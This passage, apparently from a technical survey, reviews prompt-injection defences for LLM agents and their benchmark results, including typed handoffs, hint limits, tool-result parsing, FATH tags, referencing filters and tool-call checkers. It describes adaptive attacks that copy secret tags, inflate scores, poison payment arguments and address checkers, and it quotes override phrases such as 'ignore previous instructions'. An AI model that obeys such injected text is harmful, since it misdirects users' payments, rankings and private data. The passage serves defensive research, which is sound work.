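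According to the team, the loss occurs because ordinary language in bug reports helps an agent both find and repair a fault. Suppose a user reports that a function raises an error when a list is empty and should return zero instead. The handoff can specify the file, the lines and the category "uncaught exception". It has no field for the behaviour the user wanted, so the privileged agent must guess it from the code.

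The schema falls short mainly because its fields don't cover everything a report might need to convey, rather than because they carry too few bits. In a repository with 2,048 files of 1,024 lines each, a single region of code can convey up to 34 bits: 11 for the file, 3 for the role and 10 for each line number. That is more than three times the capacity of the triage assistant's category, urgency and priority fields combined. A developer could add a field for the expected return value, but the next report might concern the wording of an error message or the order of two operations. The team says the existing schema already took considerable trial and error.

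The attack success rates of zero need less statistical support than those in the OpenClaw experiment, because they follow largely from the design. In the bug-fixing test, the injection asked the agent to create an extra file. None of the handoff's fields can contain that request, so the privileged agent never received it. The team measured the attack success rate only to confirm this, with one fixed payload for each task.

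The team's definition of an attack also matters, because it excludes inputs that only mislead the model with false information, reasoning that the model's task stays the same. The team acknowledges that an attacker could still cause the quarantined model to return a handoff that misdirects the privileged model. The exclusion is hard to apply consistently. For example, an instruction in a review to return a support score of zero changes the quarantined model's task, even though only a number reaches the privileged model.

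The calendar test is similarly narrow. The team put a marker phrase in every private event description and counted a leak only if the phrase appeared in an outgoing email. A recipient who proposes one meeting time after another can still learn when the user is busy. Any scheduling assistant reveals some of the user's availability, and the typed handoff doesn't limit how much.

### Short hints instead of types

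Hu and colleagues, including several members of the same team, tried to recover the lost utility by allowing a little prose. Their bug-fixing design also has two agents. The Explore Agent reads the bug report, while the Safe Agent runs the commands and never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters. It also sees the Safe Agent's work so far, so the hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent needs next.

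Three measures protect the Safe Agent. Software truncates or blocks hints that are too long, a detector model checks each hint for an injection, and the Safe Agent's prompt warns it to treat hints as background information. The table gives results with GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, using fixed attacks.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
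| Two agents, nothing handed over | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents, hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

The middle row shows how much this task depends on the report. An agent that received nothing from the report fixed no bugs, while one that received short hints performed as well as the undefended agent. The typed handoff fell between the two, but it was tested on a different set of bugs. A hint can include an instruction such as "return 0 for an empty list", which none of the typed fields could express.

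Hints also let the attacker pass along much more information. A hundred printable characters can carry about 657 bits, and the Explore Agent can send a new hint at every step. Hu and colleagues therefore rely on the empirical assumption that short injections rarely work against the strongest current models, especially if they must get past a detector.

They tested this assumption with an adaptive attack in two parts. First, an attacking model produced 20 hints, ten for each of two goals, refining each over 100 rounds. None made the Safe Agent carry out the attacker's command in its next step. Then they added text to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word, and it always did.

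Over complete tasks, the combined attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). A long task gives a hostile hint many chances to pass the detector, and hints did so at least once in 57 cases, but the Safe Agent usually checked them against the code and kept working on the real bug. The failed reruns suggest that the 11 successes were rare events rather than reliable attacks, though an attacker who can file many bug reports may need only one success. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

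They also varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints let the agent fix more bugs in a sample of 20, but also made optimised injections more successful. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the two agents cost about twice as much to run as one.

The utility results were more mixed on AgentDojo, where the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash and limited the hint to 200 characters. Overall utility was 62.9%, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent and 30.9% for CaMeL. Utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in the Slack environment but rose in the other three. Tasks that need more text than the hint allows can lose substantial utility even when the average rises.

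### Parsing tool results into selected strings

In January 2026, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, proposed a defence that needs no second agent with its own tools. They observed that tools often return far more than the agent needs. An agent that wants a colleague's email address may receive a whole contact record, with a comments field in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Their method, ParseData, works as follows:

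1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the software asks the model which data it expects, in what format and within what limits.
2. The tool runs and returns its result.
3. The software gives the model the whole result, together with the list from the first step, and asks it to extract only those items. Missing items become "None".
4. The agent receives the extracted values and never sees the original result.

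Some tasks need a long text, such as the body of an email to be summarised, and the extracted text may then still contain the injection. A separate module, CheckTool, shows the tool's result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, the software asks the model to remove the words that caused the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models. The attack in the table, the strongest of the three they tried, is a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. "Both" means ParseData followed by CheckTool.

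| Model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | ParseData | Both | Attack success: no defence | ParseData | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

With delimiting, the same attack succeeded 23.3%, 13.2% and 25.1% of the time on the three models. Parsing was clearly more effective against this attack, but it reduced utility, and adding CheckTool reduced it further. Qwen3-32B completed 83.5% of tasks with no defence and 45.4% with both modules. Yu and colleagues found that CheckTool sometimes mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted information the task required.

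The amount of context given to the parser also affected the results. In runs without an attack, providing the full conversation helped Qwen3-32B choose the right data and raised its task completion rate to 72.2%, from 63.9% with ParseData alone. Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell from 38.1% to 25.8%, apparently because the extra context distracted it.

With CheckTool followed by ParseData, Qwen3-32B oddly completed more tasks under attack (about 50%) than without an attack (37.1%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra processing causes mistakes on clean data and helps when an attack is present. That doesn't fully explain why the agent would do better under attack than on clean data. Part of the gap may be sampling error. The figure without an attack comes from 97 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the attacked runs repeat the tasks in different proportions.

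The parser is itself a language model, so an attacker can inject instructions into it. The prompts in the paper's appendix place the raw tool result between fixed markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside. ParseData therefore uses the kind of delimiting that adaptive attacks have defeated. The expected formats and limits are also only text in the prompt, and the method includes no ordinary code to reject values that violate them.

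An adaptive attacker could try to get the parser to put an instruction in an expected field, which is easiest when the field is a description or summary. They could also try to write text that triggers no tool call when CheckTool examines it, but does once the agent combines it with the user's request. Yu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so their results don't show how often either approach would work.

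Even a faithful parser can pass on the attacker's value. In an example from the paper, the user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and a hostile record gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format, and the agent calls the tool that the user intended. Yu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their evaluation and note that there was no benchmark for them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) has since introduced a 90-case benchmark for attacks that tamper with the user's task.

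### What reaches the model that acts

These designs differ mainly in how much of the attacker's wording can reach a model with dangerous tools, and in what stops the rest.

| Design | What reaches the acting model | What limits it | Measured utility cost | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw pipeline | Prose in JSON fields | The reader's choice of words | Not reported | Not tested |
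| Tool result parsing, both modules | Selected strings, sometimes long | A prompted model | 13 to 38 points | Not tested |
| Short hints, bug fixing | Up to 100 characters per step | A length limit and a detector model | None found | 4.7% succeeded |
| Typed handoff | Numbers, labels and short lists | Enforced schema | None found in two tasks, 23 points in bug fixing | Not tested |

A low attack success rate in the OpenClaw pipeline shows that the actor didn't follow the injected instructions that reached it, while in tool result parsing it shows that the parser usually left them out. Both results depend on how a model responds to particular wording, so a better-written attack could raise either rate. With a typed handoff, the wording of an attack can change which values the privileged model receives, but it can't add a sentence to them.

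That stronger guarantee requires limiting the size of each value, so an application may need its own check that a review score is between 0 and 10, or that a line number exists in the file.

Another problem with a filter that keeps strings is that it must preserve facts to be useful but can't identify false ones. *PARSE* (2026) describes a related system that extracts facts from retrieved documents and rewrites the text around them. The system checks that every extracted fact survives and tries again if one is missing. The paper acknowledges that this check, which preserves utility, also gives attackers a way in, because it protects a planted "fact" just as it protects a real one.

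The right handoff can differ between tasks within the same company. An assistant that schedules payments could pass on an amount and a supplier number from the company's own list, and software could compare both with the purchase order. An assistant that answers complaints needs the details of the customer's message, which a list of categories will rarely capture. The company could allow a short summary in that case and remove the model's ability to send replies, so that a member of staff reads each draft before it goes out.

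## Experiments on rejecting responses after generation

Some tasks, such as answering complaints, need free text, so a typed handoff can't keep the attacker's wording out. The application can still inspect the finished reply and discard it if the model seems to have strayed from its task. Schema and range checks help little because an answer to the attacker's question may have the right form. Researchers have instead examined the kind of answer the model gives, whether it copies a required secret mark, its own statement of which instruction it followed, and the tool calls it proposes.

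Each check can fail by letting an attack through (a *miss*) or by causing the application to discard a legitimate input or reply (a *false rejection*).

### Checking for the expected kind of answer

In response-based detection, the developer decides which answers are valid for the task and the application rejects any other reply. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on seven text tasks. They paired each of the seven as the operator's task with each of the seven as the attacker's, giving 49 combinations with 100 attacked samples each. The attack combined line breaks, a fake answer to the operator's task and an order to ignore previous instructions.

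| Operator's task | Misses, attacker's task of the same type | Misses, average over all seven | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Logical inference | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 16% | 3% |
| Spam | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| Hateful content | 87% | 15% | 13% |
| Grammar correction | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Summarising | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The averages for the first five tasks overstate how well the check works. Only one of the seven attacker's tasks was of the same type as the operator's, and that one accounts for nearly all the misses. For grammar correction and summarising, almost any prose is a valid answer, so the check rejected nothing, which is why it missed 100% of attacks and made no false rejections.

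When attacks are rare, even a low false rejection rate can block many more legitimate messages than attacks. If the triage company receives 1,000 emails a day and one is hostile, the 6% rate for spam detection would discard about 60 legitimate messages to stop at most one attack. Each zero in the table comes from 100 clean samples, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or 30 messages a day.

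Liu and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the incoming text and asked it directly whether to let the text through. GPT-4 caught nearly every attack, but it also rejected between 15% and 93% of clean texts, depending on the task.

### A random value as a test of obedience

*Known-answer detection* runs the model on the untrusted text, in this case an email, once before the real task. The application picks seven random characters, tells the model to repeat them and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the email. If the characters are missing from the reply, the application treats the email as hostile. The idea is that an injection that can override the operator's instruction should override this one too.

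This check was the best of the five detection methods that Liu and colleagues tried against the combined attack. It missed an average of 0% to 12% of attacks, depending on the operator's task, and made false rejections only in hate detection, at a rate of 7%. Simpler attacks sometimes did better. In one case, the operator's task was grammar correction, and the attacker asked for a sentiment label using only an order to ignore previous instructions. The check missed 76% of these injections, and GPT-4 answered the attacker's question correctly in 92% of the missed cases, so about 70% of the attacks both passed the check and worked.

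The random value shows that the model followed the operator's instruction during the test run. But the real task uses a different instruction, and the same email may override one and not the other.

### Secret tags in FATH

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, moved the secret into the real reply. Their method has three steps:

1. For each query, software generates five fresh tags with a keyed hash function. Two of them mark the user's instruction and the external text in the input. The others mark the model's reasoning, the authorised answer and any unauthorised answer in the output.
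2. The prompt tells the model to look for extra instructions in the external text, and to put the answer to the user's instruction inside the authorised tags. Anything it writes about the extra instructions belongs in the unauthorised section. Worked examples show the layout with and without an injection.
3. Ordinary code extracts the text between the authorised tags and discards everything else.

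Under this scheme, the model can carry out the attacker's request as long as it puts the result in the section that the software throws away.

The team took 100 instructions with accompanying text from a public collection and injected three kinds of request into each: print a web address, answer an unrelated question, or classify another text. The table compares the combined attack with an adaptive attack written against FATH.

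| Model | Attacker's request | No defence, combined attack | FATH, combined attack | FATH, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Web address | 60% | 0% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question | 98% | 1% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | Classification | 72% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Web address | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Question | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Classification | 84% | 0% | 0% |

On 510 cases from InjecAgent, neither attack succeeded against FATH with either model. Another attack used Llama 3's gradients to search for a string that would make the model print "Hacked". It succeeded 70% of the time with no defence and never with FATH.

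The adaptive attack is the most informative result because it often succeeded without the attacker learning the tags. The tags in the paper's examples have eight hexadecimal characters, so the chance of guessing one is 1 in 16⁸, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The injection told the model to put the answer to the injected instruction "within the same tags" as the user's answer, and Llama 3 often did. The defence failed because the model had the tag in its context and could copy it around any text.

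FATH differs from ordinary message authentication because the model has the tag whether it follows the user or the attacker. When a bank receives a payment order with a valid keyed hash, it can conclude that the sender holds the key, which a forger lacks. A correct tag in FATH shows only that the model wrote the text in reply to the current query, not which instruction it followed.

A comparison on GPT-3.5 suggests that sorting the answers mattered more than hiding the tags. When Wang and colleagues replaced the random tags with fixed headings, adaptive attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time. When they kept random tags around the input but stopped asking for a sorted reply, the rate was 34% to 56%. The effect sizes need confirming because the row for undefended GPT-3.5 repeats the figures for Llama 3.

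FATH also made answers worse when there was no attack. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3's average fell from 8.31 without the defence to 6.73 with it, and GPT-3.5's own average fell from 7.94 to 6.91. The team suggests that discarding the reasoning may have lowered the scores. False rejections may also explain part of the drop, since the team doesn't report how often the software found no authorised answer or an incomplete one.

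### Answers that name their instruction

Models that follow an injected instruction sometimes introduce their answer to it with a phrase such as "For the second instruction". *Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this behaviour to filter responses. Software puts the operator's instruction on the first line, splits the untrusted text into further lines and numbers them all. The prompt tells the model to state the line number of each instruction it carries out, repeat the instruction, give its answer and finish with an end marker. Code keeps the answer labelled line 1 and deletes the rest.

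The main test of indirect attacks used 900 reading questions, with injected requests for phishing, advertising or propaganda. Across nine models, from Qwen2-7B to GPT-4.1, the combined attack succeeded between 81% and 98% of the time with no defence and at most 1.4% of the time with the filter. Attacks that used the model's gradients succeeded somewhat more often against the filter. On a separate set of 208 tasks, one such attack, GCG, succeeded 3.9% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 6.3% against Qwen2-7B with the filter, compared with about 90% for both without it.

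False rejections depended on how reliably the model kept to the required layout. Without two worked examples in the prompt, some of the smaller models often failed to do so, and the filter deleted their correct answers. With the examples, the three smallest models' accuracy rose by 4 to 9 percentage points on clean reading questions and fell by an average of 1.5 points on judging sentiment. These figures count any correct answers that the filter deleted as wrong, so false rejections can't have been common.

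The low attack rates depend on the assumption that attackers don't know about the filter. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that published defences do worse than first reported when tests include adaptive attacks and varied tasks. Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker who learned the label could tell the model to begin its answer with it. To prevent this, they draw a different label at random for each query, and they report that this version still stops the standard attacks. But the attack on FATH worked without knowledge of the tags. The corresponding test here would be an injection that tells the model to give its answer the same label as the operator's instruction, whatever that label is.

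An attacker can also get past FATH and referencing by changing the model's answer to the operator's own task, because both defences work by discarding the reply to a separate task. If the false supplier persuades the model that an overdue invoice deserves a priority of 98, the model returns one triage result and correctly labels it as its answer to the operator, so the filter does not remove it.

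### Marks inside a strict schema

A developer could combine these ideas by adding two fields to the triage schema, one for a random value and one for the model's description of its answer. The validator would check that the value matches the one in the prompt and that the description fits the answer.

Constrained decoding can make such fields worthless. If the grammar permits only the random value, or only line 1 as a reference, even a completely hijacked model will output it. The fields are informative only if the model can get them wrong, so the grammar should accept any string of the right length and leave the comparison to the validator.

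Short harmful answers are harder to detect because they give the validator less to compare. Suppose the assistant must reply to a request with one word, and an attacker wants that word to be "approved". The model copies the random value, describes its answer as a one-word decision and writes "approved". All three fields are consistent. A long recital of the operator's instructions would clash with that description, but a single word fits almost any description of a short answer.

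The model's description of its result is also weak evidence, because the model writes it after reading the injection. If the injection makes the model treat the attacker's request as part of its task, the model can describe the result as what the operator wanted. Checking for a copied value and a matching description may still catch clumsy attacks that make the model abandon the layout altogether.

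### Checking tool calls against the request

A checker has more evidence for judging an agent's proposed tool call than for judging a one-word answer, because the user's request often states what the agent should do and to whom. If the user asked for a summary of an email, a call that forwards the email to an outside address is suspicious whatever the email contains.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, put a second model between the agent and its tools. The checker never sees the raw web pages or emails. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call, and a cleaned history with the names and arguments of earlier calls and a short summary or status for each result. It then makes three checks in order:

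- *Suitability.* The tool must fit the role that the operator gave the assistant.
- *Taint.* The call must serve the user's request or a reasonable step towards it.
- *Integrity.* The arguments must match the people, amounts and limits in the request or the history.

If a call fails, the checker sends the agent a structured explanation that names the broken rule and restates the permitted goal. The agent then proposes one revised call, which the software runs.

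The team used AgentDojo to test indirect attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker. The table shows results for the strongest of seven attacks. MELON, from 2025, masks part of the agent's state before a tool call, and DeBERTa is a small classifier trained to recognise injections.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
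|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| DeBERTa | 40.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| MELON | 82.5% | 35.4% | 1.0% |
| AgentVisor | 85.0% | 63.8% | 0.7% |

The other six attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time with no defence, so they are a weak test of these methods. With GLM-4.7 as the agent, AgentVisor reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 15.2% to 0.9%.

Ying and colleagues don't report how many legitimate calls the checker refused. The closest measure they report is task completion without an attack, which didn't fall. But all the completion rates for that condition are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a sample of 40 tasks. The margin of error would then be about 11 points either way, so a substantial rate of false rejections could go undetected. The checks also made ordinary multi-step tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

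Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks when it could revise blocked calls, but 13.3% in a version that only blocked them. DataSentinel, a 2025 detector that ends the session when it finds an injection, also left most tasks unfinished. In a test where the attacker's text was part of the user's message, it kept attack success below 4%, but the agent completed at most 3.3% of the tasks. If a company relied on such a detector, anyone could block a customer's complaint by adding a hostile sentence to it.

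The revised call is not checked again. The team tried up to three rounds of correction, but attack success did not change, staying at 1.7% for indirect attacks. This supports using a single round against the fixed attacks in the benchmark, but it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately provokes a refusal and targets the call that follows.

### When the checker can be injected too

A checker that read the same email as the agent would be exposed to the same injection. AgentVisor withholds the email from its checker to avoid this, but parts of the email can still reach the checker by other routes.

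| What the checker reads | Can an attacker write it? |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | No |
| The user's request | Yes, if the attacker is the user or the user pastes in hostile text |
| The name of the tool | No, but an injection can influence the choice |
| The tool's arguments | Yes, for example the body of a message |
| Summaries of earlier results | Yes, if the summary repeats wording from the result |

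Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to a supplier, and an injection makes it draft a message that begins with a note telling the security reviewer that finance has already approved the change of bank details. The checker has to read the draft because it is an argument of the proposed call. The only barrier inside the checker's prompt is the delimiters around the history, and adaptive attacks have defeated delimiters elsewhere. Hiding free-text arguments from the checker would block this attack, but the checker then couldn't notice a confidential figure in an outgoing message.

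Ying and colleagues tried injections addressed to the checker, such as an order to ignore the security check. None succeeded against AgentVisor, and the agent still completed 86.9% of tasks. With a simpler checker that lacked AgentVisor's isolation, the injections caused so many false rejections of legitimate tasks that completion fell to 54.0%. The injections were handwritten, and the team did not test attacks that search for effective wording. Nasr and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that a search would find more effective phrases.

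Two models protect better than one only if they fail on different inputs. If an agent followed 45% of injections and a checker independently missed 2% of the resulting calls, fewer than 1% of attacks would get through. But an attacker who can test attacks on both will look for an injection that the agent follows and that produces a call the checker is likely to accept, so the two rates can't be multiplied.

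A checker that has not been injected may also approve a harmful call if the user's request leaves out details the checker needs. For example, "pay the invoice in this email" gives no account number or amount. The checker can confirm that the user wanted a payment, but it has no trusted value to compare with the account number in the call. If the history includes the account number from the hostile email, the integrity check may even count it as a match.

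## Attacks whose output passes every format check

An employee of the triage company forwards a suspicious invoice to the shared inbox, with a note warning that it looks like fraud. The forger has hidden an instruction in the invoice for the email assistant to treat the whole thread as routine. The assistant returns the category "billing", *urgent* set to false, a priority of 5 and the summary "Question about an invoice". All four fields have the right type, the priority is in range and the summary contains no link. The validator accepts the record, and the warning goes to the bottom of the queue.

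Valid harmful outputs fall into five kinds, depending on which part of the output the attacker changes.

| What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A label or score | A fraud warning gets a priority of 5 |
| An argument in the right tool call | A payment the user requested goes to the attacker's account |
| The choice among permitted tools | The assistant refunds an order instead of replying to the customer |
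| The text in a free-text field | A summary tells the next model to release a payment |
| The data placed in a legitimate field | A request to an outside service includes a customer's income |

A validator that examines only the output can't reliably catch these attacks, because an honest input could have produced the same output. Useful checks either compare the output with something the attacker didn't write or limit the damage the output can do.

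### Wrong labels and scores

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4.1 graded 100 essays by ninth-grade pupils, with and without an added line demanding the maximum score. The line raised every essay's score, by between 2 and 16 points on a 27-point scale and by 6.43 points on average. A range check would not catch the inflated scores, since they are still on the scale. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, so the test shows only how much an injected line can change an undefended grader's scores.

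Injections can push scores in either direction. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), hidden requests for a favourable review made most of the tested models accept 100% of papers, and requests for an unfavourable one brought acceptance down to 0%. A few models, including DeepSeek-R1 70B, were barely affected, but they also tended not to follow the instructions for the structured output. A model that can't produce the required output may be too weak to carry out the injection, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence that it is secure.

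A higher score doesn't always change the decision. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests injections on papers that a model originally scored below 8, the acceptance level. It measures separately whether the score rises, whether it reaches 8, and whether the review lists fewer weaknesses. An injection could leave the score unchanged and still remove the criticisms that an editor would have acted on.

In résumé screening, attackers also compete with each other. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) showed experimentally that even a little added self-promotion can change a ranking. The effect was strongest when candidates had similar qualifications and few of them cheated, and it collapsed when many did. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to both boasts and direct instructions, while GPT-4o-mini largely resisted boasts but was more vulnerable to instructions. Weaker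 candidates sometimes overtook stronger ones near the cut-off, so the paper recommends extra scrutiny there. An attacker can avoid that scrutiny by scoring well above the cut-off.

For the forwarded invoice, a rule in ordinary code could give any message that comes from a staff address and contains the word "fraud" a priority of at least 80, whatever the model returns. The forger can't remove a word that the employee wrote, so to beat the rule they would have to influence how the employee phrases the warning or stop it from being sent.

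Taking the median of review scores, as the shopping agent does, suits any task where several people supply evidence independently. The median stays within the range of the honest scores unless attackers control at least half of all the scores, which may be easy if anyone can open new accounts. An essay or an email has only one source, so there is nothing to take a median of. Asking five models to grade the same essay adds little protection, because all five receive the same injected text.

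A screening system can discard text that a person wouldn't see on the page, such as white text on a white background. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested detectors for hidden text and suspicious phrases on 104 synthetic documents. They caught 94.4% of the injected résumés with no false alarms, and every payload they missed was in plain view. To beat this check, an attacker has to write something that a recruiter might notice. The paper's other result, that delimiters stopped every attack, carries little weight. The delimiters could not fail, because the paper used a simulated screening model that obeys only text outside them.

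### Wrong arguments in the right tool call

An injection can leave the user's request in place and change only a recipient, an amount or a location. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested this with JSON function calls for six tools, including email and calendar. Each case paired an ordinary request with a tool result containing a hostile argument. The model put that argument in its call 88.2% of the time, and 98.1% of its output was valid JSON. Shifting the model's internal activations in one direction cut the attack success rate to 12.4%, but JSON validity hardly changed, at 97.6%, so it did not reflect how often the attack succeeded.

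In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning. They built FactAuthBench, a set of 144 tasks in AgentDojo's four environments, and ran each task with and without hostile content. The attacker can write emails, reviews or transaction notes but can't change protected data, such as the company's record of a payee's account. An attack succeeds if the software executes a tool call containing the value the attacker wanted.

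| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: tasks completed, no attack | Qwen3.6-27B: attack success | GPT-4o: tasks completed, no attack | GPT-4o: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 93.1% | 81.9% | 57.6% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 69.4% | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| MELON | 86.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 43.1% |
| CaMeL | 43.8% | 0.7% | 39.6% | 2.1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 9.0% | 73.6% | 5.6% |

CaMeL let through only 1 of 144 attacks on Qwen3.6-27B but also prevented about half of the legitimate tasks that the undefended agent completed. AuthorityFlow, the team's own defence, sits between CaMeL and the weaker methods. It works in three steps:

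1. It divides each tool result into regions according to who can write them, and decides from the user's request which facts each region may supply. It fixes these permissions before it examines any proposed argument.
2. When the agent proposes a call, it traces each argument back to the text that supports it.
3. It allows the call only if that text really supports the value and comes from a region with permission to supply it.

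Under these rules, a transaction note could explain what a payment was for but couldn't supply the account number. The same note might be a legitimate source for a different task, so a fixed list of trusted sources wouldn't be enough. AuthorityFlow uses a language model to make these judgements, and 13 of the 144 attacks on Qwen3.6-27B still got through. Blocking a bad argument also leaves the task unfinished. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed 27.1% of tasks with blocking alone and 58.3% when a further step proposed a corrected value.

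The 2026 survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) tested defences with GPT-4o-mini on a new benchmark, AgentPI. MELON and Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls, nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. Neither did much to stop attacks that altered a tool call's argument. Progent also reduced utility to below 30%, so part of its success against tool switching came from refusing ordinary work.

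The most direct check is to compare the tool call's argument with a record that the attacker can't write, such as the account number on file for a supplier. The attacker must then get the record changed, for example by persuading someone in finance to update it, or already be a listed supplier. Amounts need a separate record, such as a purchase order.

Where no record exists, a limit on amounts at least bounds the loss. With a limit of £500 per payment, an attacker who triggers 20 payments in a day can still take £10,000, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. Setting that at £2,000 caps the loss at £2,000 a day, whatever the model does. Limits don't detect fraud, so fraudulent payments that stay within them still go through.

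### Wrong choices among permitted tools

A grammar can restrict an agent to a list of tools, and software can shorten that list for each task. One such defence, Tool Filter, has the model select the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. An attack disguised as an important instruction succeeded 42.2% of the time without the filter and 6.9% with it. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 81.4% to 68.0%.

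The remaining attacks must have used tools that the model had already selected for the user's task. Some tasks need powerful tools. Clearing out an inbox, for example, may require a tool that deletes messages, and an injection can then influence which messages the agent deletes.

The agent's choice of action can also depend on a condition that an attacker can fake. Suppose a user tells the agent to refund an order if the courier has lost the parcel, and otherwise to reply to the customer. A dishonest customer puts a fake courier report in the complaint, and the agent issues the refund. The user authorised both actions, so the refund call passes a check on the tool's name. AgentPI includes attacks of this kind, along with others that corrupt a comparison, such as finding the lowest price. MELON and Progent barely improved on the undefended agent against either kind of attack.

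Software can choose the branch based on a trusted record. If code looks up the parcel in the courier's own tracking system, the customer's report no longer affects the choice. The attacker would have to alter the tracking data or arrange for the parcel to go missing.

*Human approval.* The company can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, but this helps only if the reviewer sees enough to judge the action. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe several ways review can fail. The screen may hide the injected text, or the text may be in an encoding that the model can read and the reviewer can't. A reviewer who checks only that the agent completed the task may miss an extra action, such as sending a copy of a report to an outsider.

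If the approval screen shows only the agent's description of the refund, an attacker who controls the model also controls what the reviewer reads. The screen should show the exact call the software will execute, including the tool, customer and amount, alongside the tracking record.

### Hostile text in a free-text field

A text field can carry an instruction to whatever reads it next. Injected content reached the second agent this way in both the OpenClaw and short-hint experiments.

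Automated evaluation has the same weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a web-agent benchmark that pastes an agent's final answer directly into a judge model's prompt. An answer phrased as grading advice can therefore change the verdict.

Hostile text need not contain an instruction. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a line injected into a $500 invoice makes the assistant give the total as $50 in its summary. The summary is well formed and on topic, and the assistant calls no extra tool. Anyone who pays or files invoices from such summaries will act on the wrong figure.

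The right check depends on the reader:

- *A web browser.* Escaping stops it from treating the text as markup. The attacker then needs a flaw in the escaping code or another program that reads the text without escaping it.
- *Another model.* The controller can withhold the text and pass only a variable name. For a judge, code can sometimes compare the answer directly with a stored reference answer, so that the attacker has to know or change the reference.
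- *A person.* Software can fill in the facts that matter from trusted records. If the screen takes "approved" from the finance system, an attacker has to change that system's entry. The rest of the summary can still mislead, so staff need easy access to the original message.

### Private data in a legitimate field

An agent may need to read a customer's details for one purpose without being allowed to send them elsewhere. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether a plausible memo could make an agent treat permission to read such details as permission to send them. The task was to draft a product offer, and the prompt contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions, a memo from the attacker also claimed that launching the offer required these details. The output format had fields that could hold them.

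The team tested two DeepSeek and three Claude models from 2025 and 2026. It combined six levels of pressure, from no memo to a claimed override by a compliance lead, with four versions of the privacy rule. Each model ran once in each of the 24 combinations, for 120 sessions in total. A session counted as a leak if any of the four details appeared in the arguments of the proposed call.

| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions with a leak |
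|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Share as little data as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

Leaking calls contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. The strictest rule stopped all leaks from both DeepSeek models, but the Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. The text around the call was a poor warning sign. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without using the language of exceptions that the team searched for, so a monitor that reads only the model's explanations could have missed all of them.

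The figures don't isolate the effect of the attack. A sixth of the sessions had no memo, and the team reports leaks by privacy rule and model but not by level of pressure. Some models may have filled in the fields just because the fields were there. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks safest, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its replies contained arguments that the software could read. The team stopped each test before any tool ran, so no data reached an outside service.

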